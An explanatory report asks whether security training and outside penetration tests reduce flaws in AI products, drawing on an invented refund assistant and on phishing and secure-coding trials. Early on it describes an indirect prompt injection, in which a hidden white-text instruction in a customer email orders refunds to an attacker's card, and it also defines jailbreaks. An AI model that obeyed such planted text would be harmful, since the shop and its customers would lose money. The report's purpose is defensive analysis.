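# Do security training and outside penetration tests reduce vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems?

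## What are the two practices, and how would one tell whether they work?

Software companies commonly use security training and penetration testing to defend against attackers. Training teaches staff to recognise attacks, or teaches developers to write code that withstands them. In a penetration test, security specialists make an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system and report what they found. Both practices developed around ordinary software, office networks and email, and companies that ship AI products now commonly buy both. It is hard to establish whether either one leaves a product with fewer weaknesses, partly because nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses at the start.

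### A refund assistant and its layers

A deployed AI system is a product in use that contains a trained model, together with the application code, data sources, tools and servers around it. For example, an online shop might have a customer-service assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes answers and issues refunds when complaints seem justified. The shop is invented, but the flaws described below are of familiar kinds.

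A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in design, code, configuration or model behaviour that an attacker can use to break the system's security rules. The typical flaw in the model layer is openness to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker emails the shop a complaint that includes, in white letters on a white background, an order to refund the last ten purchases to a new card. The model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one stretch of text and may act on either. Prompt injection is called indirect when, as here, it arrives inside an email, web page or document that the model reads. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer has trained it to refuse. Someone could jailbreak the assistant into writing abuse, for instance, without obtaining a refund.

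The application code passes messages between the model and the shop's database. If it copies the order number from an email straight into a database query, an attacker can write a database command in place of the number and get the database to run it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives this attack, called SQL injection, as its example of what can happen when a program fails to check its input. The refund function, one of the connected tools, runs under an account that is allowed to refund any order for any amount, although the assistant only needs to refund the person who wrote in. The server has an administrator's page that still uses its factory password.

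The European standards body ETSI has set minimum security requirements for AI systems in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, AI adds risks in data pipelines, model behaviour and the operating environment, including indirect prompt injection and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from).

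The layers matter because a fix in one can limit the damage from a flaw in another. If the shop limits each refund to the sender's own order, the hidden instruction is of little use to an attacker even when the model follows it. The layer also affects who can make the fix. A shop that rents its model from a large developer can rewrite its own query right away, but it can only ask the developer to retrain the model.

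### Who learns, who attacks

Security training can mean two different things. Security awareness training teaches all employees, usually once a year, about threats such as phishing (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious link). Secure-coding training teaches developers to avoid and repair flaws in the software they write. *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (2024), guidance from the American standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between specialised training for practitioners, which addresses badly designed or unpatched systems, and an "all user" programme for everyone.

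At the shop, the awareness course reaches the accountant and the warehouse manager, who can neither introduce nor remove an SQL injection flaw in the assistant. The course may still protect the product indirectly, since an engineer who keeps her password secret prevents an attacker from using it to get into the server. Secure-coding training reaches the few people who wrote the assistant's database query.

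A penetration test consists of planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Scarfone and colleagues describe a planning phase in which the parties agree on rules and goals and nobody attacks anything. The testers then gather information about the target, try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect, and return to discovery whenever a successful attack opens up more of the system. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses. For example, an assistant that follows hidden instructions and a refund account without limits are each a nuisance alone, but together they let a stranger take all the money in the account.

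A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower. Software compares the versions and settings on each machine with a database of known flaws and lists the matches. It would quickly find the shop's outdated server software, but no database has an entry for this assistant's refund rules. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a scanner may rate several flaws as low-risk individually when they are dangerous in combination, leaving the assessor "falsely confident".

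Red teaming is open-ended adversarial testing towards a goal, such as getting money out of the shop by any route, including a phishing email to the accountant. For AI systems, the term often also covers attempts to elicit harmful output, which may be unrelated to security. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid vulnerability they report. It has no end date or fixed team, and the shop can't be sure that anyone has looked at the refund function.

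### Flaws in, flaws out

A finding is a vulnerability that a tester has reported. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, advise reading a tester's list as "a sample of the vulnerabilities present." A test's detection rate is the share of the vulnerabilities present that it finds. The resolution rate is the share of findings that the owner has fixed. The owner can confirm it with a retest, a second test that checks whether the findings are gone.

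Training acts on the flaws that developers introduce. Testing acts on the flaws that they remove, and it does so only if somebody repairs what the testers report. A rough model puts the two together, for a period of, say, one year:

flaws later = flaws now × (1 − detection rate × resolution rate) + new flaws

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of existing flaws that the test eliminates. The rest remain, and the year's new flaws add to them.

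In an invented example, the assistant starts the year with 40 flaws. The testers find 30% of them, or 12, and the company fixes 40% of those, or 4.8 on average. Meanwhile, the developers extend the assistant and add 10 new flaws. The assistant therefore ends the year with an average of 40 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) + 10 = 45.2 flaws, which is more than it started with but fewer than the 50 it would have had without the test.

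| Invented scenario | New flaws | Share of findings fixed | Flaws after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no training | 10 | – | 50 |
| Test only | 10 | 40% | 45.2 |
| Test, and training that prevents a fifth of new flaws | 8 | 40% | 43.2 |
| Test, with every finding fixed | 10 | 100% | 38 |
| Training, and every finding fixed | 8 | 100% | 36 |

On these figures, finishing the repairs helps the shop more (7.2 fewer flaws) than the training does (2 fewer). The ranking can reverse with other inputs. In a young product whose developers add 60 flaws a year, the same training would prevent 12, more than the extra repairs could remove.

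If the shop repeats the same routine for many years, the number of flaws approaches the level where removals equal additions, which is new flaws ÷ (detection rate × resolution rate). This level is about 83 for the test alone, 67 with training and 33 with full repair. A practice with a modest effect in its first year can therefore matter a good deal later, and a study that stops after twelve months would miss most of that effect. These long-run figures assume that the detection rate stays constant, but testers probably find the easy flaws first, which makes the remaining ones harder to find each time.

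The model also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a severe one and assumes that repairs introduce no new flaws. It treats the two practices as independent, although a developer who reads a penetration test finding may stop making that mistake, and a trained developer may be better at fixing the flaws that testers find.

Counting the findings fixed also understates repairs that deal with a whole class of flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one such repair in the Firefox browser. Researchers had several times escaped the browser's protective sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla's engineers changed the design to freeze those prototypes by default, which would count as only a handful of fixes. When they later set AI models to search for escapes, they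 found in the logs many attempts along this route, all of which failed.

Flaws in the model layer fit the scheme least well. The assistant may follow a hidden instruction in some attempts and ignore it in others, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Suppose retraining cuts that rate from 60% to 5%. Whether the flaw then counts as fixed depends on how many emails an attacker can send.

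### Why the easy measures mislead

A penetration test gives a company a count of findings, which equals the number of flaws present multiplied by the share the tester detects. A fall in that count from one year to the next therefore doesn't necessarily show progress. A tester who detects 30% of the flaws in a product with 40 will report 12 findings, while a tester who detects 70% of the flaws in a product with half as many will report 14.

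The results of a penetration test can depend heavily on who does the testing. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals a flat fee to attack the same live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked each for at least ten hours of work. Each person made between 3 and 13 valid findings. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Two of these were found by most of the group, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. If the university had hired the most productive tester one year and the least productive the next, its findings would have fallen by 77% with no change to the network. All ten were competent enough to find at least one critical flaw. The spread may be narrower for a single application than for such a large network, and the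 study's scoring rewarded complex attacks over easy ones, which could have led participants to try different approaches.

Better tools, like better people, find more flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one Firefox release. An early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a release soon afterwards. Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026. It attributes the rise to both more capable models and better ways of directing them. Firefox had not suddenly become less secure, as one of the bugs was 20 years old. Judging the browser by the number of flaws found would have made its security look worst in the month when its engineers fixed the most.

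NIST recommends evaluating a training course at four levels: the participants' reaction to it, what they learned, whether their behaviour at work changed, and what results followed for the organisation. A quiz at the end of the course is convenient, but it measures only the second level. A developer can recognise SQL injection in a multiple-choice question and still write it into a query when a deadline is close. For a secure-coding course, the result that matters is the number of flaws in the product, which belongs to the fourth level.

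Course completion does not reach even the first level. It measures compliance with a training policy, not awareness, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods. Completion figures can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. In *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), a case study of one government agency's awareness programme, the figures once came out low because employee rosters were out of date. The programme's leader still saw some value in them because they at least showed that people knew they had to take the course, which is a fair claim about coverage.

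### The study that would settle it

Even if the shop counted flaws properly before and after a course and found fewer, it could not conclude that the course caused the drop, because something else might have. NIST gives the example of an organisation that introduces AI tools, trains its staff to use them and requires a supervisor to approve each use. The organisation must then work out whether the training or the supervision produced the result. Türpe and colleagues had the same problem when they followed one software team for a year after a penetration test. The team fixed most of the findings in the two months after a security workshop, but the researchers could not tell whether the workshop or the release cycle was responsible.

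Random assignment can separate the effects of training and testing from other differences between teams and products. Investigators would take a large number of AI products and randomly choose which development teams receive the training, which products receive an outside test, which get both and which get neither. On average, the groups would then be alike in skill, age of code, release schedule and everything else. Investigators should assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because colleagues share code and talk to one another.

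A year later, testers would attack every product, with the same time and instructions for each, and count distinct, confirmed flaws by severity. They should not know the teams' assignments, because a tester who has heard that a team took the course may look less hard. Several testers should work on each product and pool their findings, since the professionals who tested the university network had little overlap in what they found. An AI agent could be one of the testers, provided the investigators use the same version throughout and confirm its reports by hand. In the university experiment, 82% of submissions from one configuration of the researchers' own agent were accepted as valid, compared with only 55% from another.

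The code's version history would show when each flaw was introduced. Flaws introduced after the course would help measure the effect of training, and those introduced before the first test would help measure the effect of testing and repair. These effects correspond to the two terms of the model. The design does not require withholding known critical flaws from product owners to preserve a control group, which would be unethical. Products without an early test are first tested at the final count, and their owners receive the report immediately.

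The harder obstacle is the number of products the study needs. On the invented figures, and with final testers who again detect 30% of vulnerabilities, an average product would show 13.6 findings without training and 13.0 with it. Identical products would differ by more than that through chance alone. If the counts vary only as independent random events do, the study needs about 580 products in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repairing every finding has a larger effect (13.6 against 11.4), so about 42 products in each group would be enough. Real products differ from one another far more than this calculation assumes, which raises both sample sizes, although counting vulnerabilities at the start and following the products for longer would lower them somewhat. A company with a dozen AI products could not run either comparison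 on its own.

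## Does general security awareness training change what employees do?

Awareness training is much easier to test by experiment than penetration testing. A company may have only a dozen AI products, but it can have thousands of employees, and it can send each of them a simulated phishing email and record who clicks. Several randomised trials of this kind at large employers found that training had a small effect, no effect or, occasionally, a harmful one. The trials measured clicks, passwords entered and suspicious emails reported, but did not count flaws in products.

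### Ten lures at a healthcare provider

The most informative trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 19,789 employees responded to eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing. Each month, the provider sent every employee one of ten phishing emails, or lures. Employees who clicked the link failed.

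The provider randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked on a phishing email saw only an error page. In the other four groups, clicking opened a page of instruction on phishing, a method called embedded training. Two groups got a static page of tips, and two got an interactive page with questions. For each type of page, one group got generic advice and the other got a discussion of the email they had clicked on.

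The choice of lure mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would record a 94% fall in clicks even if its training had no effect. A control group that receives the same lures helps avoid attributing such a fall to training.

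| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Averaged over all ten lures, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 1.7 percentage points fewer in the trained groups. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. The benefit is probably real, but small. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports it as 2%, meaning two percentage points rather than 2% of the clicks.

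The trial also covered the yearly awareness course, supplied by the training company KnowBe4. Every employee had to take it, so there was no untrained group. The researchers instead compared employees by how long ago they had finished the course, reasoning that a useful course should help most when it is fresh. They found no significant relation between time since training and failure rate. Employees who had finished within the past month failed about as often as those who had finished more than a year ago and were overdue to retake it. This comparison could not detect a benefit that never fades, since nearly everyone would have had it, but earlier research gives little reason to expect one.

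### Who reads the page?

More than half of the embedded training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Depending on the version of the training, between 37% and 51% of sessions had no recorded time, although browser software that blocks scripts may account for some of these.

Embedded training also reaches only the people who click, which was about a tenth of the staff in a typical month, yet 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven lures, and so received no training, before falling for the last one.

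Among employees assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. This result looks more promising, but it doesn't show that making everyone finish would produce the same improvement. Employees were randomly assigned to be offered the training page, then decided for themselves whether to complete it. Someone who works through a set of questions after an embarrassing mistake is probably more careful or less rushed than a colleague who closes the window, and might have clicked less often anyway.

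Careful people may be more likely both to finish training and to avoid phishing links, but Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection. If carefulness explained the result, employees who finished the static page should have done better too, and they did not. This is some evidence that the interactive page's questions taught people something. However, finishing the static page took only a scroll and a click, while finishing the interactive page required answering every question. Employees completed 24–33% of static sessions and 16–24% of interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive page may simply have been more diligent, a possibility the researchers leave open.

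Each additional static session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing again, but this result has the same problem, because only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions.

### Why the studies disagree

An earlier trial found that training made employees slightly more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them were sent to a voluntary training page if they fell for an email, and the other half were not. The half offered training clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of the emails they received, and the other half clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%. The harm in this trial and the benefit in San Diego were both less than two percentage points.

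The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it "made me feel safe", perhaps because they thought the company had just stopped a real attack. This evidence is weak, since only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it.

A second trial tested the instruction separately from the reminder that comes with it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks and counted a failure only when someone submitted login details. Some employees who failed got the training page. Others got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. Employees in a control group were not told when they had failed.

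Among those who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group (ten people) fell for all three lures, compared with 0.7% of the group with the training page (one person) and 1.5% of the group with the warning email (two people). The numbers of people are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. But the warning worked about as well as the training on this measure, and it was better at preventing repeated clicks. The researchers concluded that embedded training helps by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. They also made employees who had failed twice go through the material, and found no significant improvement.

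In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit from mandatory training. They sent monthly simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company during 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained control group, and the emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have caused some or all of the fall.

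The study's other main figure has a similar weakness. About 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which Tóth and colleagues attribute to the training. But if training did nothing, and every employee received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance of failing each (the average rate in the study), about 78% of those who failed would still fail only once.

Laboratory studies also tend to find that training helps, partly because their participants pay attention to it. Ho and colleagues cite one in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than almost anyone in the San Diego study. Many laboratory studies are also small. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists improvements in experiments with 36 and 40 participants, and no improvement from a training video in one with 101. A quiz straight after a lesson is also a poor predictor of how employees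 handle email when they are busy.

Employees also forget what they learn. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training, but four or five months later they were no higher than before it. In another study, the gain was gone after one month. Lain and colleagues sent their simulated phishing emails a few weeks apart because earlier work had estimated that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days. If these estimates are right, the benefit of a yearly course lasts less than half the year.

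### Newer evidence

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test at an American financial technology company with 12,511 employees. It compared a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, and no training. Neither course had a significant effect on clicks or on reports of suspicious emails. The difficulty of the lure again made more difference, with click rates rising from 7% for easy lures to 15% for hard ones.

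This result is weaker than its sample size suggests. Company rules required most employees to take the training, so the control group had only 462 people, each of whom received one email. If about a tenth of them clicked, the margin of error for the control group's click rate would be nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego, though it does count against a large one.

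The same researchers had announced in a poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), that interactive training increased reporting by 37%. The poster appears to describe an earlier stage of the same study, with a sample of about 4,000. The increase was no longer significant in the full data.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one lure had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data cannot show what would have happened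 without one.

Repeat clicking largely disappeared after people saw pages that told them how to report an email or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits. This is a useful lead for training designers, but each campaign paired one email with one page, so it is hard to separate the page's effect from the email's.

### From an employee's click to an AI product

Phishing matters to a company that ships an AI product because employees have access to the product's code and credentials. At the online shop with the refund assistant, for example, an attacker who tricks a developer into giving up a password may be able to read the source code, find the database query that accepts commands from customers, and copy the credentials that the refund function uses. If the developer's account has permission to change the code, the attacker could also add a new flaw.

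Rozema and Davis cite phishing campaigns in 2022 and 2023 that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations and cost the casino operator MGM Resorts an estimated $100 million. The trials of awareness training measured only whether employees clicked a link or submitted a password, so the effect of training on break-ins has to be estimated.

The effect is likely to be small, because an attacker often needs only one person to make a mistake. Suppose twenty developers can change the assistant's code, and each receives a phishing email as effective as the average one in the San Diego trial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. Not every click leads to a break-in, but in the first trial by Lain and colleagues, 73% of clicks led to a more dangerous action, such as submitting a password.

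A more generous calculation assumes that break-ins through phishing fall in proportion to clicks, by about an eighth. The benefit then depends on what share of break-ins begin with phishing. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of 16% of breaches, while Tóth and colleagues cite a US government agency's figure of more than 90% of successful attacks. Training would prevent about 2% of all break-ins if the first figure is right and about 11% if the second is.

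Technical measures seem to help more than training does. In the first trial by Lain and colleagues, a short warning at the top of suspicious emails cut clicks by 64%, from 3,964 to 1,427. The company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant phishing. The effect could be weaker where legitimate emails carry warnings too. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Both can protect an employee who has already clicked. Ho told the University of Chicago that insurers and regulators often require annual training, and that these requirements are "probably not providing good value in their current form."

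Even if employees resisted phishing perfectly, the shop's AI assistant would still have all its flaws. The awareness course also wouldn't help against a customer's email with a hidden instruction to issue refunds. Such an email resembles phishing, but it goes to the model rather than to an employee who took the course.

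## Does teaching developers secure coding lead to fewer flaws?

Secure-coding training targets the flaws that an awareness course leaves in the product, such as the SQL injection flaw in the shop's refund assistant. Researchers have seldom checked whether trained developers write safer code. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024), in *Training Developers to Code Securely*, found no earlier study with this as its main question. The closest evidence comes from a 2020 master's thesis, which their search evidently missed, and an April 2026 experiment. Both found fewer flaws with training, but neither can show that the training caused the reduction.

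### What training do developers get?

Ryan and colleagues asked 962 developers whether anyone had offered them training in software security or privacy, and 39.6% said yes. When asked to describe it, some wrote about phishing courses or videos on privacy law, and only 220 people (22.9% of the sample) described training in secure coding. The true share could be higher, since another 75 said they had been offered training but didn't describe it. It could also be lower, because the researchers recruited through social media, personal contacts and a conference talk, and developers who care about security were probably more willing to answer.

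The training varied widely. Thirty-five people seemed to receive it continuously, while 31 got it once a year or only once. One developer described regular hacking competitions. Another had to read a document about the company's focus on security and sign a statement confirming they had done so. Evidence that the competitions reduce flaws would be no reason to expect the document to do the same.

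Earlier research is confusing, partly because people have misread it. In a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, teams wrote software to a specification and then attacked one another's programs. Some contestants had taken a related online security course. The first analysis, in 2016, found that the course had a fairly large effect, with a p-value of 0.086. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the course did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Two papers in 2020 reported no significant effect in the same data, and researchers reviewing the literature later cited one of them when they asked why education "is not working". Ryan and colleagues object that the data never supported that conclusion. The p-value can be above 0.05 even when the benefit is real, and some contestants who skipped the course may have studied secure coding elsewhere.

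They also point out a discrepancy in a laboratory study. Its text reports that security classes were associated with safer code, but its table shows a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that people who had taken classes did slightly worse.

### One company's bug bounty

*OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020) is a study of a technology company with about 300 software engineers. The company had run a private bug bounty since 2015. In 2017 it began sending developers to a training event where teams defend small networks of web services against attack. By the end of 2019, outside researchers had submitted 522 reports that the company accepted as valid and resolved.

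Šmarjov tried to trace these flaws to the projects that introduced them, and interviewed 11 project leaders to check his method. He then compared 78 completed projects on the company's web application according to whether the leader had taken the training beforehand and whether the team had filled in a checklist of secure coding practices.

| Projects | Number | With a reported flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
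| Leader trained | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Leader not trained | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 | 45% |

Of the projects whose leader had no training, 46% had a reported flaw, compared with 24% when the leader was trained. That is a little under twice the rate, but the odds were 2.74 times as high (p = 0.042). The odds ratio is larger because odds divide the number of projects with a flaw by the number without one, rather than by the total.

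This result is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.02, practically no difference, to about 7.4. Šmarjov used a chi-square test, which can produce p-values that are too low in small samples. A common correction for this raises the p-value to about 0.075. Some statisticians consider that correction too strict, but the result is barely significant without it. If one of the 13 flawed projects with an untrained leader had received no reports, the uncorrected p-value would have been 0.083. Šmarjov acknowledges that he may have assigned some flaws to the wrong project.

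The age of the projects could also explain part of the difference. The company began organising its work into these projects in mid-2018, and the bounty data end in December 2019. Outside researchers therefore had more than a year to find flaws in a feature finished in autumn 2018, but only weeks for one finished in November 2019. Šmarjov did not adjust for this. He also counted leaders as untrained if they took the training only after their project had ended, which is correct but probably makes the untrained group's projects older on average.

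Suppose reports arrive at a steady rate and training does nothing. The gap between 46% and 24% would still appear if the untrained leaders' projects had been open to reports for an average of 12 months and the trained leaders' projects for roughly five. A smaller difference in age would explain only some of the gap. The thesis does not give the projects' ages.

Other results in the thesis give little evidence that the training helped. Among the 25 projects with flaws, having a trained leader made no significant difference to the severity of the flaws or to the amount the company paid for the reports. Projects whose leaders scored well in the training event had no fewer flaws than those whose leaders scored badly, although a competition score is a crude measure of what someone learned.

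Šmarjov also modelled the number of flaws in each project, using both the number of trained developers and their share of the team. In a team of four, about the average size, training one more person adds 0.58 flaws through the number trained and removes 0.66 through the share trained. The net effect is close to zero, a reduction of 0.07 flaws per project.

The event's list of topics included SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page that other users open) and secure server configuration. It did not include failures of access control, which let users reach data or functions meant for someone else. These were the most common flaws in the bounty and made up 37% of the valid reports. A real training effect should be larger for the kinds of flaw the event covered than for those it did not, so it would have been useful to compare them. Šmarjov leaves this to future research.

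### Twelve developers and an AI assistant

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), twelve developers each built the server side of a user-management system twice, once before training and once after. The work included logins, password resets and document handling, and everyone used the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Half the developers started with one set of tasks and half with another, then they swapped. Reviewers inspected all the code, whereas a bug bounty reveals only the flaws that outsiders happen to find.

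The training taught developers to work out where in the software each protection belongs, such as in the framework (the ready-made code an application is built on) or in the application's own rules. It also gave them a template for their requests to the AI, in which they had to describe the feature they wanted and specify the software versions, who should have access to what, how to handle invalid input, and their security assumptions.

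The reviewers confirmed 162 weaknesses in the first set of systems and 111 in the second, a fall of 31.5%. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. Nine developers improved on a score weighted by severity, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.0059).

| Kind of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Authorisation and access to data | 30 | 14 |
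| Logging, error messages and information leaks | 28 | 20 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and cryptography | 16 | 15 |
| Availability and resistance to abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Configuration and debugging | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions and browser requests | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 8 | 5 |

Even after training, the average system had about nine weaknesses, roughly five of high or critical severity. A company could not safely release it without further checks.

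The experiment's main weakness is that it had no untrained group. Every developer built one system, took the training and then built another, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Swapping the task sets guards against one set being easier, but it doesn't rule out the effect of practice. Kharma and colleagues accept that their design cannot prove cause and effect.

There is some evidence that practice alone did not produce the improvement. Authentication and authorisation, which the training emphasised, accounted for fewer than half of the original weaknesses but nearly three-quarters of the overall reduction. Practice alone might have spread the improvement more evenly. But these were also the most common problems in a system for managing users, so developers may have learned most about them from their first attempt.

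Two of the paper's authors reviewed each system independently and then settled their disagreements, which limits careless errors but not bias from a shared hope that the training would work. The paper does not mention hiding from them which systems came after the training. Severity ratings are especially open to this bias, and the severity-weighted score gave the strongest result. The simple count of weaknesses, which depends less on these ratings, also fell significantly, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.037).

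The prompt template makes it hard to know what the developers learned. Kharma and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reduced the weaknesses in AI-written code by changing the prompts, without training any developers. If the template caused most of the effect here, a company could skip the course and put the template in the AI assistant's standing instructions, where it would apply to every request, including those from people who would have missed the training. But a template with a space for security assumptions is of little use to someone who does not know what to write there. Giving a third group the template without the lessons would have helped separate the effect of the template from that of the lessons.

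The experiment measured flaws in an ordinary web system, but many AI products contain one. For instance, the shop's assistant needs code that decides which orders a customer may see. With the invented figures used earlier, 31.5% fewer new flaws would mean about 7 a year instead of 10, leaving the shop with about 42 flaws instead of 45 at the end of the year. This estimate assumes that the whole improvement came from the training, that it applies to every kind of flaw in the product, and that it lasts a year, though Kharma and colleagues did not test the developers again later.

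### What companies claim

Large companies have reported bigger reductions, but with weaker evidence. During a campaign to make Windows more secure, Microsoft taught all its Windows engineers to write secure code. It later said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year after its release than Windows 2000.

Microsoft made many other changes at the same time. Its new process, described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, included automatic code scanning, code reviews, a final security review by an independent team, and threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone might attack a design. Engineers found half of the bugs in the Windows campaign through threat modelling. Training may have helped them do it well, but comparing the two versions of Windows cannot separate the effect of training from that of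 the reviews and tools.

Critics also questioned the counting because Microsoft had added a fourth severity level, "important", between the two releases, and so might have rated the two products by different rules. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replies that the company had re-rated the Windows 2000 bulletins on the new scale for an earlier comparison of the first 292 days after each release. This addresses the change of scale, but the company was still rating its own flaws, and the count covered only the vulnerabilities that came to light in those 292 days.

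The training vendor Secure Code Warrior makes a similar claim. In *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure-by-Design Upskilling Initiatives*, Madou (2024) reports that the company's customers reduced their vulnerabilities by 22% to 84%. Those with at least 7,000 developers reduced them by 47% to 53%. The data came from 26% of the company's customers, but Madou does not explain how he chose them or how they counted vulnerabilities, and he describes no comparison with untrained developers.

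Each of these omissions could inflate the result. Customers who are pleased with the training may be more willing to share their data. A company that buys training after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if the training has no effect. Chance may also explain why smaller companies had more extreme results. A team that goes from five flaws to one has cut them by 80%, but it could easily go back to five the following year.

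To make the claim credible, Secure Code Warrior could run a randomised trial like the one outlined earlier, in which some teams at its large customers take the course a year before the others. It would then need to publish results for every participating customer, with flaw counts adjusted for the amount of code written. With thousands of developers at a single company, the trial should be feasible.

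### Defaults, checklists and bonuses

Training relies on every developer remembering the right precaution every time. A safe default is a setting or function that is secure unless someone deliberately changes it, so it also protects code written by developers who have forgotten their training or never had any. Ryan and colleagues want both training and technical solutions like these, but they quote two researchers who argued in 2008 that the industry should build and enforce such solutions instead of assuming that it can educate developers.

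Freelance developers in one experiment left security flaws that secure defaults could prevent. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small website with user accounts and told them to pay attention to security. Some used Google's AI model Gemini and others used no AI. The researchers checked the 138 working websites for five common flaws and found that developers avoided only about two on average.

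About 95% of the websites were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Using Gemini made almost no difference to how often this flaw appeared. The developers used Flask, a Python web framework that needs an add-on to protect against the attack. Django, another Python framework, turns on protection by default in new projects. With that default, many of the websites would probably have been protected even if their developers had never heard of the attack, although Jost and colleagues did not compare frameworks.

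Developers with previous security experience avoided slightly fewer flaws than those without (1.95 against 2.20), but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against training, because the researchers relied on self-reported experience and grouped developers who had taken a course with those who had worked in security or pursued it as a hobby. General programming experience helped modestly.

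The results from Kharma and colleagues also suggest that defaults could prevent some weaknesses. Weaknesses that developers could best fix in the framework, for instance by changing its settings, fell from 48 to 23 after training. A company could supply many of those settings in the starter project that its developers copy, which would also help developers without training. But 85 of the 111 weaknesses left after training were in the application's own logic and policies, where general defaults are less useful because they don't include application-specific rules, such as that the shop's assistant should refund only the customer who wrote in.

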